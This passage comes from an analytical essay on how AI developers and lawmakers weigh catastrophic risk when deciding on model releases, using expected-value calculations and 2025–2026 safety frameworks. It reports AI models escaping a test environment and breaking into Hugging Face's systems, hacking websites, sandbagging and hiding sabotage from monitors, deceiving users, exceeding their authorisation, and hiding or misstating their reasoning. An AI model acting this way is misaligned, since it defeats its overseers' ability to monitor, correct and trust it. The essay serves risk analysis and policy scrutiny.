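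Capping the loss assigned to any outcome avoids the sharp boundary and keeps tiny probabilities from dominating. If no loss can count for more than $10,000 trillion, a release worth $1 billion is acceptable whenever the probability of catastrophe is below one in 10 million. However, once a loss is near the cap, further deaths barely affect the decision. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which a capped rule ranks a coin toss that risks a year of suffering for 10^80 people above one that risks it for 10^10, because the first toss also gives one person an extra enjoyable day if the coin lands the other way.

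*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* reaches a similarly unwelcome result for rules that try to ignore small probabilities only where they cause problems. Such a rule either gives verdicts as extreme as those it was meant to prevent or leads to circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with A again and less money.

Expected value reasoning is more consistent than ignoring tiny probabilities, but for many AI releases the choice between them may not matter. The probabilities of catastrophe are often between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, far above the level at which ignoring them looks attractive. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, even people who ignore tiny probabilities should take extinction seriously, because its probability is plausibly too high to ignore.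 Whether the risk from a single release is also large enough to count depends on who applies the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, a developer could ignore a release that carried a 1 in 200,000 risk, while a regulator responsible for 200 such releases would face a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 and would have to count it.

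## How AI developers and lawmakers decide

The leading AI developers set capability thresholds and publish frameworks that describe what they will do when a model reaches one. They don't decide on a release by comparing the probability of a catastrophe with a break-even probability. California, New York and the European Union have built rules around these frameworks. A release decision still depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much harm it would do and how much risk is acceptable, but the companies usually state only some of these.

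### What the frameworks specify

The table gives one threshold each from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the framework Meta published in February 2025, and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8.

| Developer | A model reaches the threshold if it can | Response | Size of the harm |
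|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards during development and before release | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | Replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Wider protections against misuse, and advice to policymakers | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
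| Google DeepMind | Give attackers with low or medium resources substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | A written safety case before release | "Severe", without a figure |
| Meta | Uniquely enable an attack with catastrophic results | Stop development | Described in scenarios, without a figure |

None of these frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework does specify the size of the harm, which is enough to calculate a break-even probability. For a release worth $1 billion, it is about 0.5 percent if the harm would cost $200 billion and 0.1 percent if it would cost $900 billion. But OpenAI requires only safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership decides what is sufficient.

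In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none had stated a quantitative risk tolerance or said what capability would make them pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague document would score low.

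In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues treat acceptance criteria and marginal risk as unsolved problems. Acceptance criteria are the rules for deciding when a risk is low enough, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. Meta's threshold is based on marginal risk because it applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack. If ten companies each had a model that could enable the same attack, none would uniquely enable it, and all ten could pass.

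In February 2026, Anthropic moved towards judging its models by marginal risk. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must say so and compare its safeguards with its competitors'. If this justification plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk assessment. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide.

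### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's policy also requires the company to explain every three to six months whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The first assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the risk from sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low", but with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept it in a position to do beneficial things.

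That tests the company more than it tests any single release. Suppose nine releases each have an expected value of $900 million and a tenth has an expected loss of $5 billion. The ten together have an expected value of $3.1 billion, so the company passes, although the total would be $5 billion higher without the tenth. Anthropic's policy does call for an analysis of each important model, or of similar models together, which could catch the bad release. But the benefits it lists, such as safety research and support for legislation, have no common unit with the risks.

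The August assessment has more of the structure of an expected-value calculation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic formalised its treatment of misalignment, meaning harmful aims or conduct by the model itself, but did less of this for its other dangers. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company divides misalignment into types and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

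probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic estimates the factors in words. It calls severe misalignment that has spread unnoticed through a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. Two readers could accept this assessment and still interpret it differently. One might take it to mean a 0.1 percent chance of misalignment and an 80 percent chance of prevention, and the other might take it to mean 5 percent and 50 percent. If such misalignment would always cause a catastrophe without the safeguards, the first reader's risk is 0.0002 and the second's is 0.025. With the costs in the running example, the first would release the model and the second would withhold it.

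Anthropic published risk estimates for new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given group tries to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. With ten such groups, the range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the totals Mowshowitz reports.

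The top of this range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic also observed that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that such an event would do at least about $20 trillion in damage. It expects the worst new weapons to be at least ten times as damaging. If they did $200 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. For a cost-benefit test, Anthropic would also have to say how much of that loss its own models add. If they added a tenth, their share would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year, and the benefits might exceed the low end of that range but not the high end.

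Mowshowitz thinks the figures are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon escapes by accident. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as a high estimate when the model behind it may be wrong. One advantage of publishing numbers is that critics can dispute a particular step, as he did, which is harder when a risk is only described as "low".

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over 11 months, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in August. Mowshowitz adds that about 50,000 people were involved, and that the filters were off because the traffic was labeled for internal use. There is no sign that anyone made a weapon, but the February verdict had relied on filters that did not cover all the traffic. Ord and colleagues warned that this kind of error can outweigh a small calculated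 risk.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set of tests, by Mowshowitz's account, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. The known rate is about 1 incident per 47,000 runs, but the delay in discovering the incidents matters more for the third factor in the formula, because safeguards can't stop harm that nobody notices.

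METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. This doesn't mean the risk was high. A reader without METR's access could not have told whether the rating was sound. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* cautions that the new assessments still rely largely on the company's own account of itself.

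### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released one model that had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks and withheld another that behaved badly in tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, during which Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model two days after the announcement. Axios' *"Welcome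 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that selected organisations got access first and paying customers were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the threshold is concrete, and a company selling a product had little reason to exaggerate it. The evidence for the safeguards is harder to turn into a risk estimate. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI also had other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse and closer monitoring of risky accounts, so the real figure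 should be lower. How much lower depends on whether requests that get past the model's refusals also tend to get past the classifiers.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it. In July 2026 the company had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in that evaluation and let the models try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but how much it shows depends on the number of tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3 percent.

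OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which counts against the other findings. When researchers told it to, Astra could underperform on tests without getting caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulated deployment with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the monitors that produce such flags are less reliable on a model that can evade them.

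To check the decision, an outsider would need to know the probability of severe harm with the safeguards in place. Suppose Astra, released without safeguards, would have a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Safeguards that prevented 95 percent of that risk would lower it to 0.05 percent, an expected loss of $500 million, and a release worth $1 billion would be the right decision. If they prevented 80 percent, the risk would be 0.2 percent, an expected loss of $2 billion, and the release would be a mistake. OpenAI said the safeguards were sufficient but didn't give a figure for the risk without them or for the share of it they prevent.

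On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. But the new model was less honest about its own actions and worse at staying within its authorisation. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

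The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of how a model behaves, even when the capability thresholds would not require it to. GPT-6.1 need not have posed a greater risk of catastrophe than GPT-6. Because GPT-6 was already on sale, withholding GPT-6.1 deprived customers only of its advantages over GPT-6. If those advantages were worth $200 million, a 0.0005 probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $500 million, would be enough to make the release a mistake. The same probability would have been acceptable for the first Astra if that release was worth $1 billion. OpenAI could therefore have applied the same rule to two equally dangerous models and released only one.

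OpenAI could also have withheld GPT-6.1 without considering a catastrophe. Suppose customers gave the model 100 million tasks, it exceeded its authority in one out of every 1,000, and each such case caused $3,000 of damage on average. The damage would total $300 million, more than the $200 million improvement. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* by comparing the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

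Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the same collection of comments but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

### Whether Mythos 5.2 crossed a threshold

Even a threshold that concerns only a model's ability requires judgement. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and decided that it had not reached the company's higher threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

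No one can run the decisive experiment of giving the model to a weapons team. Evaluators instead compare its answers with experts' and measure how much it helps people with harmless laboratory work. The best trials so far have studied novices, who face different obstacles from a funded team that lacks one specialist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Those models were more than a year older than Mythos 5.2.

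Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Agreement that a model is probably below a threshold may not be enough for a release. Suppose Anthropic is 90 percent sure that a model is below the threshold, where the risk of catastrophe is 0.0001, and the risk above it is 0.01. The overall risk is

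0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

which is slightly above the break-even probability in the running example. At 95 percent confidence, the risk falls to about 0.0006 and the release is worthwhile. A verdict of "not crossed" could describe either case.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. The public can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Because the safeguards differ, a wrong verdict about which side of the threshold a model falls on matters more, and the resulting risk depends heavily on how well Anthropic vets the applicants.

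### Doubts about unreleased models

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the next models may be too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

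More than two dozen sources are enough to show that the dispute is real, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common their view is. The sources also don't give probabilities, and two employees who put the risk of a release at 1 percent and 50 percent could both call a model too unsafe. Still, these employees may have seen results that an official rating leaves out, so the argument for using all the available information applies to them, as it did to the human reviewers who spotted four of the five risky models.

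OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a fair objection to the cost table at the start, which gives withholding a value of zero. The Hugging Face break-in involved models that OpenAI had not released. Suppose internal use of a model is worth $200 million and carries a 0.0004 probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe, while a public release would raise the total benefit to $1.2 billion and the total probability to 0.0009. Internal use has an expected value of about −$200 million, and release has an expected value of about $300 million. Release is therefore the best option, and shutting the model down is better than keeping it internal. If release also had a negative expected value, shutting the model down would be best.

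A decision to withhold a model can reveal little about the developer's reasons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that was apparently more powerful than its best public model, and Axios reported that the company had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz suggests two plausible reasons. Model 2 may be too specialised for internal work to be worth selling, which would imply a small benefit from release, or it may be too dangerous to sell, which would imply a large risk.

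### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
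- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't define "material" with a number or forbid a release above some level of risk, so a company that published a lax framework and followed it would comply.

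SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also unsuitable for a release decision because of the size of the harm it covers. If a release is worth $1 billion and an incident would cost just over $1 billion, the break-even probability is almost one half. Anthropic uses the same term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. Its statement that catastrophic risk is low therefore doesn't mean that the risk as defined by SB 53 is low.

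New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The ban didn't include a numerical limit on risk either, but it would have forced a court to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

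The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the two-step procedure. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code's safety chapter lists four such risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs this chapter agrees to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, define in advance what it will accept, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

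However, the company sets the acceptance criteria and can define them by capability. It can also express its estimates in words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

| Rule | Must the developer assess the risk? | Does the rule forbid some releases? | Does it require a numerical probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, under its own framework | Only those that would breach that framework | No |
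| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, under its own framework | Only those that would breach that framework | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, including probability and severity | Yes, if the risk fails the company's own criteria | No |

### Thresholds or risk estimates

The case for capability thresholds is that people can test abilities now but may never be able to check a probability of catastrophe. Two laboratories can run the same model on the same software flaws and compare the results. Astra showed a dangerous ability when it took control of a computer through its browser, and people could see this without agreeing on the number of potential attackers. Thresholds also let a company prepare safeguards before it needs them, and they leave less room for the conveniently low risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues expect companies to produce.

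This advantage is weaker for thresholds that no test can measure directly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether the rate of AI progress has doubled and whether automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. The doubling is relative to both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. The company reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also narrowed its threshold for new weapons in May. These changes may all be improvements, but Mowshowitz now expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold without seeming dangerous, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to act on obvious dangers that their rules don't cover, as OpenAI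 arguably did with GPT-6.1.

A threshold also can't show how good the safeguards need to be, but a range of risk estimates can. Suppose OpenAI had estimated that Astra would have a 1 to 5 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster without safeguards. A release worth $1 billion breaks even at about a 0.2 percent chance, so the safeguards would have to prevent between 80 and 96 percent of the risk. Outside testers could then ask whether a model that refused 91.5 percent of a set of test requests, with classifiers and monitoring behind it, was likely to reach 96 percent against attackers who keep trying. Anthropic's range for biological weapons is too wide to settle a release decision, and another company could publish a narrow range that was wrong. But if a company states its assumptions with the range, critics can see what evidence would change it.
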